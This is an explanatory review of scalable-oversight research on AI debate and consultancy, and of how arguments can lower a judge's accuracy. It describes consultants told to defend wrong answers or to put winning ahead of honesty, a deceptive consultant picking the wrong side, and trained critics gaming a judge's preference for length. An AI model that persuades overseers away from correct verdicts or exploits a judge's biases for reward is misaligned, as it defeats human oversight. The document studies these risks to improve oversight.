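# When AI debate or advice makes a judge less accurate than answering alone

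## Judges, debate, consultancy and the option of answering alone

Scalable oversight is AI safety research on how to supervise AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Many of its methods give the supervisor help from other AI systems. In debate, the best-known method, two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question and a judge picks one. The judge may be a person or a smaller model, and researchers assume it is weaker than the debaters. Researchers hope the arguments will make the judge more accurate. In some experiments they made judges less accurate, because judges who began with the right answer gave it up after reading a case for the wrong one.

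The need for a weak supervisor comes from how developers train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people score or rank a model's outputs, and training pushes the model towards whatever scores well. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, point out that if people cannot tell true outputs from false ones, training teaches the model to sound truthful. Developers can replace the people with another model, but a developer has no stronger model to check its strongest one. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, consider it natural for a previous-generation model to judge the next generation as development proceeds. In their experiment, a small Gemini model judged the mathematics of a larger one. The larger model started slightly below the judge's level and soon overtook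 it.

A judge's verdict can serve as a training reward. In one experiment, the judge voted eight times on each solution, so a solution with six favourable votes earned 0.75 and the critic who had argued against it earned 0.25. The model being trained can learn to exploit any mistake the judge makes regularly. Wrong approvals do more damage than wrong rejections, because an approval teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while a rejection only withholds reward from a good answer (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*).

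The verdict can also settle a single case, such as whether to accept one code change or one reading of a contract. This use differs from the original proposal in *AI safety via debate*, where Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) designed debate for training and expected that a trained system could afterwards answer without a debate.

### One question, argued in different ways

Suppose the question is whether a tenant gave notice in time. The lease ends on 31 August and requires sixty days' notice. The tenant posted the letter on 30 June, sixty-two days before the end, and the landlord received it on 3 July, fifty-nine days before. A clause near the back of the lease makes notice effective on the day of posting, so the right answer is yes.

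In a debate, one AI system defends "yes" and another defends "no", and both can read the lease. Under the rules that Michael and colleagues used with human debaters, the debate would run as follows.

1. The judge reads the question and the two options, and writes down a probability for each.
2. Both debaters write opening statements at the same time, without seeing each other's. The "yes" side quotes the posting clause. The "no" side quotes another clause, under which notices must reach the landlord's address, and argues that a letter in the post has reached nobody.
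3. The judge reads both statements, asks questions or explains what is still unclear, and revises the probabilities.
4. The debaters reply one after the other, and the rounds continue until the judge stops them. The judge's last probabilities are the verdict.

The scoring gave the judge a reason to report honest probabilities and to stop once another round would add little. Each debater's score depended only on the final probability the judge gave that debater's answer, whether or not the answer was true. Later experiments often use a simpler form, in which the number of rounds is fixed and the judge stays silent, then picks one of the options.

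In consultancy, a single AI system, the consultant, argues for one answer without an opponent. The experimenter usually makes that answer wrong half the time. The judge still sees both options and can question the consultant between speeches. If the consultant is assigned "no", the judge will hear a lot about the delivery clause and may never learn of the posting clause. Michael and colleagues designed consultancy as a worst case of training on human feedback, in which one person faces one expert who cannot be trusted.

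In open consultancy the consultant argues for the answer it would itself give, which is closer to ordinary advice. This changes the score a judge would get by always agreeing with the consultant. When the consultant's answer is assigned, that score is 50%. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024), the consultant's own choice was right on 84% of the text questions where nothing was hidden from the judge, so a judge who always agreed would have scored 84% on those. Elasky and colleagues prefer to compare debate with open consultancy, because forcing a consultant to defend answers it does not believe makes consultancy artificially easy to beat.

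Every result also depends on whether the judge may read the lease. If only the debaters can read it, there is an information gap. Irving and colleagues suggested this arrangement when few AI systems outperformed people, with a debater who knows more than the judge standing in for one who thinks better. Michael and colleagues hid science fiction stories about 28,000 characters long from their judges and let debaters reveal up to 250 characters of verified quotation per turn. Without an information gap, the judge can read the lease too and could find the posting clause unaided, so anything the debaters add must come from better reading and reasoning.

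### The 2018 argument for debate

Irving and colleagues based their proposal on the claim that in a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." A liar has to keep a false story consistent with everything the opponent may raise, while the opponent needs to find only one flaw. In their example of choosing a holiday, Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited service takes two weeks. The judge does not need to have thought of passports beforehand. The debaters follow a single line of argument to a point that the judge can settle, and leave out the many considerations that neither side expects to win on.

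The game is zero-sum, so each debater gains from exposing the other. The hope was that at equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its strategy, both would tell the truth as convincingly as they could. Neither debater has to lie in this version, because each picks its own answer and both may pick the same one. Experiments that assign a wrong answer to one side therefore test a harsher setup than the original design.

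A comparison with computational complexity supports the claim that a very limited judge could in principle supervise far stronger debaters. The judge in this comparison is a program H that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question q. H can decide the questions in the class P without help. If an adviser can supply a proof x, H can check any claim for which some x makes H(q, x) true, and these claims make up the class NP. If an opponent can then reply with y, the adviser wins only if there is an x such that H(q, x, y) holds for every y. If the number of alternating turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, optimal play settles every question in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory.

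The program H, however, makes no mistakes in its final check and is unaffected by tone. Irving and colleagues knew that people are different. People tend to judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion. They may fail to follow a technical step or a long chain of steps, and some questions depend on many weak pieces of evidence that no single line of argument captures. Irving and colleagues supposed that debate works when judges are above some threshold of ability, but left open whether people reach it. Their first worry was that a judge would cling to a false belief. They gave less attention to the opposite problem, that a judge would give up a true one.

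In the one formal experiment in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), the judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random, and 88.9% when an honest and a lying debater took turns choosing them. The experiment could not have shown debate making a judge less accurate than answering alone, because the judge saw none of the digit before the debate and the debaters could not lie about a pixel. The correct answer is less sure to win when debaters can argue more freely. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) allows that in some debates misleading arguments may let a compelling lie defeat the correct answer.

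Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people each read one AI debate about a detective story with a known culprit. In most of the debates, one side's speeches contained a rhetorical device such as needless jargon, extra length or a logical fallacy. Verdicts moved 8.6 percentage points towards that side (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). This estimate may be too high because the researchers kept only manipulations that had already swayed at least one of six language models. The devices helped the true side as well as the false one. Still, verdicts shifted even though the facts of each story stayed the same, and a refutation in a debate can help only if the judge recognises it.

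### Why an ideal judge loses nothing by reading

A judge can always ignore the transcript of a debate or consultancy and give the answer they would have given alone. A judge who did this every time would match their unassisted accuracy, which is how often they are right when answering alone with the same information. If assisted accuracy is lower than that, over enough questions to rule out chance, the judge must have given the transcript more weight than it deserved.

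An ideal judge can do better by using the transcript than by ignoring it. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that if a reasoner updates correctly, free information never lowers the expected result of a decision. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don’t Look Now*, illustrate the theorem with a bettor who may listen to a tip on a horse race. The tipster is much like a consultant, and need not be reliable as long as the bettor has a view of how reliable he is.

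The following proof covers a question with two options. Let p be the judge's probability for "yes" before reading, and p(t) the probability after reading transcript t. Answering alone, the judge expects to be right with probability max(p, 1 − p). With the debate, that probability is the average of max(p(t), 1 − p(t)) over the possible transcripts. Because p is the average of the p(t), the probability with the debate is at least as high as the probability without it. Choosing the more probable answer for each transcript is at least as good as choosing one answer for all of them.

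The theorem holds on average, so a particular tip can still mislead. It also assumes that reading takes no time or effort, which is not true of a debate. The theorem concerns how accurate reasoners expect to be, and a judge's actual accuracy will match that expectation only if the judge's probabilities match how often such transcripts accompany right and wrong answers. Ahmed and Salow argue that the theorem can fail when observers cannot tell exactly what they have observed, as when they glance at an unmarked clock, but this hardly applies to a transcript that the judge can reread.

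Following whichever case looks stronger in a debate can help a judge who is often wrong alone but hurt one who is usually right, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a judge answering alone gets 80 of 100 questions right. The case against the judge's first answer looks stronger in 30% of debates when that answer is right and in 60% when it is wrong. The opposing case therefore looks stronger on 24 questions the judge had right and 12 the judge had wrong. An ideal judge keeps the first answer on all 36 and still scores 80. A judge who follows the stronger-looking case loses 24 right answers, gains 12, and scores 68. With the same percentages, a judge who starts at 50 and follows the stronger-looking case loses 15 right answers, gains 30, and scores 65.

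Competition between debaters does not guarantee that the transcript contains useful information either. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) treats debate as a game in which debaters can say anything without penalty and care only about winning. Chen and colleagues prove that in the worst equilibrium an ideal judge's error rate is the same with or without the debate, because the messages contain no new information about the answer. Real judges can become less accurate than they would be without the debate, because they respond to confident claims and invented evidence. The result is a worst case, and Chen and colleagues accept that debate has been informative in other experiments.

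### Judges with nothing to lose

Many of the encouraging results come from judges who would have been close to guessing if they had answered alone. In 91% of the debates that Michael and colleagues ran, the judge's opening probabilities lay between 45% and 55%, because the judge had not read the story in question. These judges reached 84% accuracy with debate and 74% with consultancy. This is good evidence that debate can convey information from an expert to an outsider, and in 2024 Khan and colleagues found a gain with AI debaters in a similar setting where the passage was hidden from the judge. These results don't show whether debate leads judges to abandon correct answers, because the judges almost never had one at the start.

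Debate may not help a judge who already knows a good deal. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked judges for an answer before and after each debate and hid no source text from them. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.26% to 78.95%, narrowly missing statistical significance (p = 0.068), while GPT-5.2's rose from 84.85% to 90.40%. A judge that starts out accurate can therefore lose accuracy through debate, but does not always do so. Kenton and colleagues (2024) also found that, on questions with no information gap, judges were sometimes less accurate with debate than when answering directly.

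### Prompted and trained debaters

Most experiments prompt existing models to argue for an answer rather than training them to debate. The 2018 argument is about debaters that training has pushed towards their best strategies, so prompted debates test it only indirectly. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge this in their 2024 study and add that their debaters had already been trained to be honest, which may have handicapped whichever side had to defend a falsehood. But prompted debates are the closer match for someone who plans to have off-the-shelf models argue over live questions.

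The few studies that train debaters give reasons for both hope and caution. In the 2026 experiment by Kenton and colleagues, a model trained against a critic reached a peak accuracy of 74.7% on unseen mathematics problems, compared with 72.6% for one trained on the judge's unaided verdicts, and the judge remained reliable for much longer. That result depended on limiting each critique to 150 words. In early runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won on almost every problem because the judge favoured length.

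## Measuring what the judge would have scored without help

To tell whether a debate or a consultant made a judge less accurate, an experimenter has to estimate what the judge would have scored on the same questions without the arguments. Small choices in that estimate can create false signs of harm or hide real harm.

### A separate group, or the same judge twice

One option is to have a separate group of judges answer without help, so that the assisted judges haven't committed themselves to an answer before the debate. This makes the comparison noisier, because the two groups also differ in knowledge and care. Suppose 100 people answer alone and 80% are right, while 100 others answer after a debate and 74% are right. The 95% confidence interval around that six-point fall extends almost 12 points either way. Carro and colleagues spread 507 people over five conditions, and when they compared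 two versions of debate, the confidence interval for the difference ran from −15.0 to +13.3 points. With groups of that size, a fall of ten points could easily go undetected.

The other option is to ask the same judge before and after the debate or advice. If 10 of 100 judges go from right to wrong and 4 go from wrong to right, accuracy again falls by six points, but the interval shrinks to about 7 points either way because each judge is compared with their own earlier answer. McNemar's test, which Carro and colleagues used, compares just those two counts. Chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as 10 to 4 about 18% of the time, so even this design needs more than 100 judgements to establish a six-point fall.

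When a judge answers both before and after a debate, the first answer can affect the second. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) had language models choose between two possible latitudes for a city. They then gave each model the answer of a fictitious model with a stated accuracy, in a prompt that either showed the first answer or replaced it with "xx". Opposing advice changed 39.2% of the answers of Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, when the first answer was visible and 85.0% when it was hidden. A before-and-after test that keeps the first answer in view may therefore understate how often a debate would mislead a judge who had not yet answered.

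Asking the judge twice can also overstate the harm. Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, paired models' multiple-choice answers with conflicting answers and reasoning from other models. They presented each conflict both as a user's objection in the next turn of the conversation and as two answers side by side in a single prompt. GPT-4.1 abandoned 23.5% of its correct answers when a user objected and 13.4% when it compared the two side by side. Six of the other seven models also abandoned more correct answers when a user objected. The exception, GPT-4o mini, abandoned 26.8% when a user objected and 35.7% in the side-by-side comparison.

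These findings are compatible because Kumaran and colleagues varied whether the model could see its earlier answer, while Kim and Khashabi always showed the earlier answer and varied whether the objection came from a user during the conversation. With a model as judge, an experimenter can avoid both effects by collecting the unassisted answer in one conversation, running the debate in a separate one that leaves out that answer, and matching the results by question. Human judges can't forget their first answer, so the experimenter can instead ask a random half for one and send the other half straight to the debate. Any difference in final accuracy between the halves, beyond noise, is the effect of answering first.

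### The same information in both conditions

The judge who answers alone should have the same material as the judge who gets help. Kenton and colleagues (2024) ran two baselines on tasks where only the debaters could read an article. The judge answered alone without the article in the first and with it in the second. Judges who saw a debate were more accurate than the first baseline but not the second.

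The right baseline depends on what judges will have in practice. In the example of the tenant's notice, suppose judges will normally have the lease. Both the assisted and the unassisted judge should then have it in the experiment. If the assisted judge sees only the clauses that debaters quote, the experimenter will attribute errors caused by the missing pages to the debate. If only the assisted judge has the lease, the experimenter will attribute any accuracy gained from reading it to the debate. Differences in time, search tools or the amount of reasoning a model may do before it answers distort the comparison in the same way.

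"Alone" is ambiguous when the judge's job is to check somebody else's answer. Elasky and colleagues distinguish a judge that solves the problem itself from one that sees a proposed solution with no argument attached. One of their judges, Gemini 3 Flash, solved 12.5% of the grid puzzles in the ARC-AGI-2 test. A coin toss on whether a proposed solution is correct would score 50%, so almost any protocol would look helpful compared with 12.5%. The fair baseline is the judge's accuracy when it sees only the proposed solution.

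Kenton and colleagues suspect that training prepares models better for answering questions directly than for judging debates, so a judge may do worse with a debate even when it has the same information in both cases. If so, practice at judging might remove some of the drop below the baseline, but anyone who uses the judge as it is would still get less accurate answers.

### Asking again with nothing new to read

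Judges sometimes change their answers for no reason. Suppose a judge has a 70% chance of being right on each of 100 questions and answers afresh every time. About 70 answers are right at first. When the experimenter asks again, about 21 of those turn wrong, and about 21 of the 30 wrong ones turn right, so accuracy stays at 70%. If the experimenter had shown the judge a debate in between that had no effect, and looked only at the answers that were right at first, they would conclude that the debate had made 30% of them wrong.

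To correct for this, a control condition has the judge answer again without reading anything new, and only changes beyond that rate count as persuasion. In *Stability vs. Manipulability*, Dutta and Moharir (2026) repeated the original prompt exactly and found that 2 of 200 verdicts changed. None of 200 changed after a neutral request to reconsider. They set the models to always give their most probable output, which removes most of the randomness. Kumaran and colleagues left the randomness in, and Gemma changed some answers even without advice when its first answer was hidden, most often those it was least confident about. It changed none when its first answer was visible, so the control has to display the first answer as the debate condition does.

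The wording of the control matters too. Kim and Khashabi found that "Are you sure?", followed by a different answer, overturned 42.5% of correct answers on average across eight models. A full counterargument overturned 45.2%, and a flat statement of what the answer should be overturned 75.7%. A request that hints at doubt or names an option is already a form of persuasion. The control is also useful with human judges because some will improve just by thinking longer the second time, and without it that improvement would be attributed to the debate.

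### Who chooses the side

Assigning the consultant a wrong answer half the time can by itself make advice look harmful. For example, a judge might answer 80 of 100 two-option questions correctly alone, then switch answers half the time when the consultant disagrees, whether or not the consultant is right. The assigned consultant opposes 40 of the judge's right answers and 10 of the wrong ones, so the judge loses 20 right answers, gains 5 and scores 65. If the consultant instead chooses its own side, is right 90% of the time and makes mistakes unrelated to the judge's, it opposes 8 right answers and 18 wrong ones. The judge then loses 4 right answers, gains 9 and scores 85.

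When a judge is this poor at telling good advice from bad, the change in accuracy is half the gap between the consultant's accuracy and the judge's own. A consultant who is right half the time will therefore lower the accuracy of any such judge who would be right more than half the time alone.

Roger (2024), in *Open consultancy*, argued that researchers should let the consultant choose which side to argue, even if they suspect it of trying to deceive them. In his proposal, training rewards the consultant according to how convincing the judge finds its case, and the user then takes the consultant's chosen side as the answer. If the consultant can make the correct answer more convincing than the wrong one, it gets more reward by arguing for the truth, whatever it would prefer. If it can make both equally convincing, a deceptive consultant can choose the wrong side every time, whereas assigning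 sides at random would leave the judge right half the time. Roger replied that anyone who knew a question was like this should decide at random instead of consulting an AI system.

He also expects open consultancy to beat debate when judges react unpredictably. Suppose the correct case is on average 0.2 standard deviations more convincing than the wrong one. A judge who compares one of each will pick the right answer only about 56% of the time, because random variation in the judge's reactions is much larger than that difference. A consultant who cannot predict this variation will always choose the side that is more convincing on average, which is the correct one.

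One commenter objected that how convincing an argument is depends on what else the judge sees with it. A non-expert might accept a proof that the square root of 3 is rational and, separately, a proof that it is irrational, but would have a better chance of telling which is sound by reading them together. Roger agreed that this often matters, but thought that which tasks it matters for is an open empirical question.

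Another commenter, who had worked on earlier debate experiments, said their team had assigned sides evenly to make it easier to tell a good protocol from a poor one. That is hard to do when judges can already score well just by agreeing with an open consultant. The commenter did not expect anyone to use a consultant with an assigned side to answer real questions. For someone deciding whether to use AI advice, testing open consultancy on their own questions better predicts how the advice would work for them, while the assigned version is a stress test of what could happen if the adviser became unreliable.

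### Challenges that always oppose the first verdict

Which side the AI argues for matters just as much when it argues after the judge has answered. Dutta and Moharir had GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini judge which was better in each of 100 pairs of chatbot responses. Human preferences, available for 86 pairs, served as the standard. After each verdict, they challenged it by expressing doubt, citing experts who disagreed, or giving reasons for one of the responses. In the main experiment, the challenge always favoured the response the judge had rejected. In a second experiment, they counterbalanced the challenges, choosing which response to favour without regard to the judge's verdict.

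| | Challenge always opposes the verdict | Counterbalanced |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts changed, all challenges | 49% | 19.4% |
| Verdicts changed, citing experts | 74% | 31.7% |
| Agreement with people before | 67% | 63.7% |
| Agreement with people after citing experts | 48% | 60.5% |

Citing experts reduced agreement with people the most in both experiments. Agreement fell by 19.8 points (before rounding) when every challenge opposed the verdict, and by 3.3 points when the challenges were counterbalanced. Expressing doubt or giving reasons did not reduce agreement in the counterbalanced experiment.

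Much of the difference follows from how many first verdicts were right and how often the challenges opposed them. When the challenges always opposed the verdict, the judges changed 45% of their right verdicts and 54% of their wrong ones, so they were slightly more willing to abandon a mistake. But 68% of the first verdicts were right, so out of every 100 verdicts, about 31 went from right to wrong and 17 from wrong to right. That made 64% of the changes harmful, compared with the 68% expected if the judges had changed verdicts at random. With counterbalancing, about half the challenges support the judge's first verdict, so arguments have far fewer chances to overturn a right one.

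The counterbalanced experiment also casts doubt on how much the content of the challenges mattered, because a challenge seems to have unsettled judges whichever response it supported. Judges ended up preferring the response the challenge favoured 49.4% of the time, compared with 51.3% after a neutral request. Since about a fifth of verdicts changed, judges must have moved away from the favoured response about as often as towards it.

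A test that always challenges the judge's answer is appropriate for a workplace where a critic will challenge every decision. It exaggerates the harm from an adviser whose position does not depend on the judge's answer. Debate differs from both because one debater always opposes the judge's first answer and the other always defends it.

The mix of questions can also change the result. Kim and Khashabi chose their pairs so that the model's first answer was right about half the time. On average, full counterarguments overturned 45.2% of right answers and 66.4% of wrong ones. In an evenly split sample, that is a net gain of almost 11 right answers per 100. If those rates held for a model that began with 80 right out of 100, it would lose 36 right answers and gain 13. Carro and colleagues likewise arranged for about half their judges to start with a false belief about the topic, so the 41.3%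 accuracy their human judges had before the debate partly reflects that design. A test meant to predict harm on a real workload needs the same proportion of easy and hard questions as that workload.

### Agreeing with the stronger model

A protocol can beat the unassisted judge and still do worse than accepting the stronger model's answer. In *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), people scored 55% alone and 71% after consulting a model that scored 75% on its own. To measure this second baseline, the model's own score, experimenters only need to ask the model the same questions directly.

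Deference is a poor method of oversight, however, because a judge who always agrees with the stronger model catches none of its mistakes. A good score today also doesn't protect the judge if the model later begins to mislead. A protocol that scores slightly lower than deference may still be worth using if it exposes some of those mistakes. Experimenters can check this by reporting results separately for the questions the stronger model gets wrong.

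### When most answers deserve the same verdict

Accuracy can be misleading when a judge has to approve or reject proposed answers and most of them are right. Suppose 90 of 100 proposed answers are right. A judge who approves everything without checking is 90% accurate. A second judge, who does check, approves 78 of the right answers and rejects 8 of the 10 wrong ones, but is only 86% accurate.

Elasky and colleagues faced this problem because consultancy made their judges more inclined to agree with the proposer, whether or not the proposer was right. They therefore reported macro-F1, which is the average of two F1 scores, one for each verdict. For the verdict "wrong", let h be the number of wrong answers the judge rejects, m the number of wrong answers the judge approves, and f the number of right answers the judge rejects. Then

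F1 = 2h / (2h + m + f).

The F1 for "right" is calculated the same way, with the two verdicts swapped. The judge who approves everything gets 0.95 for "right" and 0 for "wrong", which gives a macro-F1 of 0.47. The second judge gets 0.92 and 0.53, which gives a macro-F1 of 0.73.

Macro-F1 still depends on the mix of answers. If half the proposed answers were wrong and the second judge checked them as well as before, macro-F1 would rise to 0.83. Experimenters should therefore compare it only between conditions that use the same questions, as Elasky and colleagues did. Macro-F1 also doesn't account for how bad each kind of mistake is. Someone who considers one wrong approval as bad as ten wrong rejections needs the count of each.

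## Splitting the net effect into corrections and losses

A correction is a question that the judge gets wrong alone but right with help, and a loss is the reverse. On every other question the judge is right both times or wrong both times, so the change in accuracy is corrections minus losses, divided by the number of questions. A small change can therefore mean that the help caused few corrections and few losses, or that it caused many of both in similar numbers.

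### Break-even accuracy

Let p be the judge's unassisted accuracy. The loss rate h is losses as a share of the answers that were right at first, and the correction rate c is corrections as a share of the answers that were wrong at first. Losses then make up ph of all questions and corrections make up (1 − p)c, so the change in accuracy is

(1 − p)c − ph.

The net effect is zero at the break-even accuracy, p = c/(c + h). A protocol with these rates makes judges who start below that level more accurate and those who start above it less accurate.

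For example, if h is 10% and c is 30%, break-even accuracy is 75%. A judge who gets 60 of 100 questions right alone loses 6, gains 12 and ends with 66. A judge who gets 90 right loses 9, gains 3 and ends with 84. Both judges have the same h and c, but the second has more right answers to lose and fewer wrong ones to correct.

Break-even accuracy depends only on the ratio of c to h. If h were 1% and c were 3%, break-even accuracy would still be 75%, but the protocol would change a tenth as many answers. If a loss matters w times as much as a correction, break-even accuracy becomes c/(c + wh). With w = 2, it falls from 75% to 60% in this example.

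Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence v.s. Critique*, derived the same accounting for self-correction, in which a language model reconsiders its own answer without outside help. In some of their experiments, they asked each model the question again. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, Llama 3 70B abandoned 15.3% of its right answers and corrected 49.3% of its wrong ones. About 12 questions in every 100 went each way, so its accuracy barely changed, from 76.3% to 76.4%. DeepSeek 7B's accuracy was almost as steady, going from 57.8% to 57.6%, but it changed only about one answer in 100. In debate, corrections and losses can also nearly cancel out. Li, Liu and Yuen (2026), in *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate*, counted 6 losses and 5 corrections behind a half-point fall.

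If someone could choose when to ask for help and knew exactly which answers were wrong, they could gain 12 points from Llama's revised answers but only half a point from DeepSeek's.

If the rates stayed the same, a judge who used the same protocol many times would also end up at break-even accuracy. In the example with h at 10% and c at 30%, each round closes 40% of the remaining gap to 75%. The judge who starts at 90% falls to 84% and then 80.4%, while the judge who starts at 60% rises to 66% and then 69.6%. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, found that rates measured in a single round predicted accuracy well over five rounds of self-correction. The models were given only their latest answer each time. A debate judge sees a growing transcript with new arguments, so single-round rates may not predict accuracy as well over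 extra rounds of debate.

### Debate and consultancy on COVID-19 claims

Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recorded judges' verdicts before and after AI help. They surveyed 650 people in the United States and chose 68 as judges, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half sceptics who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks did not work. The judges assessed a balanced set of true and false factual claims, such as whether pregnant women with the virus run a higher risk of severe illness.

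Each judge first marked the claim true or false and gave a confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-4o then argued for three rounds, with a written response from the judge, before the judge answered again. The researchers assigned each consultant's side at random. They instructed the AI systems to put winning ahead of honesty and let them cite a collection of reliable and misleading web sources that the judges could not consult.

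Across 448 consultancy sessions and 448 debate sessions, mainstream judges were 15.2 percentage points more accurate after debate than after consultancy, and sceptical judges were 4.7 points more accurate. Both figures compare debate with consultancy, so finding out whether either improved on the judges' own first answers requires counting corrections and losses.

In consultancy, mainstream judges were right at first in 63.4% of sessions. They went from right to wrong in 22.9% of all sessions and from wrong to right in about 15.5%. Dividing 22.9 by 63.4 gives a loss rate of about 36%, and dividing 15.5 by the remaining 36.6 gives a correction rate of about 42%. The rates in the following table are calculated this way from the published figures. Rahman and colleagues did not report them in this form.

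| Mainstream judges | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 227 | 232 |
| Loss rate (h) | about 36% | about 13% |
| Correction rate (c) | about 42% | about 43% |
| Break-even accuracy | about 54% | about 76% |

The judges began consultancy well above its break-even accuracy, and their accuracy fell from 63.4% to about 56%. In debate, judges corrected wrong answers at almost the same rate but gave up right ones far less often. If they had also started at 63.4% in debate, these rates would have taken them to about 71%. So roughly half of the 15-point difference between the protocols comes from consultancy lowering accuracy, and half from debate raising it. Almost all of the difference comes from the lower rate of losses in debate, which suggests that the second debater helped mainly by keeping judges from giving up right answers.

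However, at these rates a judge with 76% accuracy would gain nothing from debate, and a judge with 90% accuracy would lose about 7 points. If each loss counted as much as two corrections, the break-even accuracy would be about 62%, slightly below where the mainstream judges began.

Selection and practice could account for some of the fall in losses, because Rahman and colleagues ran the consultancy sessions first, then picked 51 of the 68 judges for the debates, favouring people who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The harm from consultancy is also uncertain. The percentages correspond to about 52 losses and 35 corrections, and if the two were equally likely, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 9% of the time. The uncertainty is larger than this figure suggests because only 34 people supplied those 227 sessions. Debate also appeared to help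 mainstream and sceptical judges by different amounts, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.13).

Rahman and colleagues also split the consultancy results by whether the consultant argued for the right verdict. Consultants arguing for the wrong verdict overturned just over half of the initially correct answers they opposed, leaving those judges 49.3% accurate.

Break-even accuracy also depends on how often the consultant is wrong. For example, a judge might abandon half of their right answers when the consultant is wrong and none when it is right, and correct 60% of their wrong answers when the consultant is right and none when it is wrong. If the consultant is wrong half the time, h is 25%, c is 30% and break-even accuracy is about 55%. If the consultant is wrong one time in ten, and equally often on the questions the judge finds easy and hard, h is 5%, c is 54% and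 break-even accuracy is about 92%. Break-even accuracy measured in a test with assigned sides is therefore far too low for an adviser that chooses its own side and is usually right.

### Right answers that were only guesses

Some of the correct answers a judge loses were lucky guesses. A judge who guesses on a two-option question is right half the time. If the judge knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest, their accuracy is p = k + (1 − k)/2, which gives k = 2p − 1. A judge who scores 80 out of 100 knows 60 of the answers and guessed another 20 correctly. The mainstream judges started at 63.4%, so they would know about 27 of every 100 answers and guess about 37 correctly. If they were also sure of some false answers, the share they knew would be higher, because fewer of their correct answers would be guesses.

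Guessing again inflates both rates even when the judge has read nothing new. Suppose the judge with 60 known answers and 40 guesses guesses again on those 40. Of the 20 guesses that were right, 10 become wrong, and of the 20 that were wrong, 10 become right. The score stays at 80, but the loss rate h is 10/80, or 12.5%, and the correction rate c is 10/20, or 50%.

Those rates give a break-even accuracy of 80%, which is the judge's own score. The two match for any judge who guesses again on two-option questions, because c is 50% and h is (1 − p)/2p, which makes c/(c + h) equal to p. If a study finds a break-even accuracy close to the judge's starting accuracy, the help may only have prompted the judge to guess again.

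For a judge who starts at 63.4% accuracy, guessing again would produce a loss rate of 29% and a correction rate of 50%. Mainstream judges in consultancy had a loss rate of 36% and a correction rate of 42%. Most of their changes of mind could therefore have been fresh guesses, although guessing alone should not reduce accuracy. Rahman and colleagues did not include a control condition in which judges simply answered again.

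Lucky guesses can be removed from the losses by calculation if we assume that they differ from unlucky guesses only in luck. An argument should then leave both equally likely to end up right. After consultancy, mainstream judges ended up right on about 42% of the questions they had first got wrong. If all of those first answers were unlucky guesses, then 58% of the lucky guesses should have turned wrong, which is about 21 losses per 100 sessions. The actual total was 22.9, which would leave only about 2 losses among the 27 answers the judges really knew, a loss rate of about 7% instead of 36%.

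The same calculation fails for debate. It predicts about 21 lost guesses per 100 sessions, but at a loss rate of 13% there were only about 8 losses in total. Evidently the judges weren't choosing at random, and many must have leaned towards the right answer for some reason or kept their first answer. The 7% figure for consultancy is unreliable too, because the same kind of people were judging the same kind of claim.

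Survey researchers have a more developed version of this correction. In *Supporting Information for Guessing and Forgetting*, Cor and Sood model forced-choice questions, where people guess more because they cannot answer "don't know". They want to measure learning, which a plain comparison of scores before and after a lesson understates, because somebody who guesses correctly and then learns the answer shows no improvement. To separate knowledge from guesses, they assume that people do not lose knowledge over short periods. That assumption is reasonable for a lesson, but it rules out the losses an experimenter wants to measure when an AI system argues for wrong answers.

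A single right answer may be luck, so the experimenter needs repeated answers to tell whether the judge knows the answer to a question. If the judge is a model, the experimenter can ask it each question ten times in separate conversations, without debate or advice, and count the question as known if every answer is right. A judge guessing at random between two answers would pass this test on about one question in 1,000. A judge that leans toward the right answer and gives it 80% of the time would pass on about 11% of such questions, so the experimenter may want more than ten repetitions.

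The repetitions have to vary, because a model set to give its most probable output will repeat a lucky answer every time. A model that always picks the first option will appear to know half the answers, so the experimenter should also swap the order of the options between repetitions and, where possible, reverse the wording so that the right answer changes from "yes" to "no". The baseline for the known items is one further unaided answer that isn't used to select them. If the judge gets 99% of these items right on that extra attempt and 91% right after a debate, the debate has lowered its accuracy by 8 percentage points on questions it could reliably answer alone.

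Repeated sampling can also give separate rates for each question. For questions with fixed options, Yang and colleagues present the model with each option in turn as its previous answer and measure the probability that it then chooses the right one. This gives a correction rate even for questions the model almost never gets wrong on its own. In a test of debate, however, a judge may give up a planted answer more easily than one it reached by its own reasoning.

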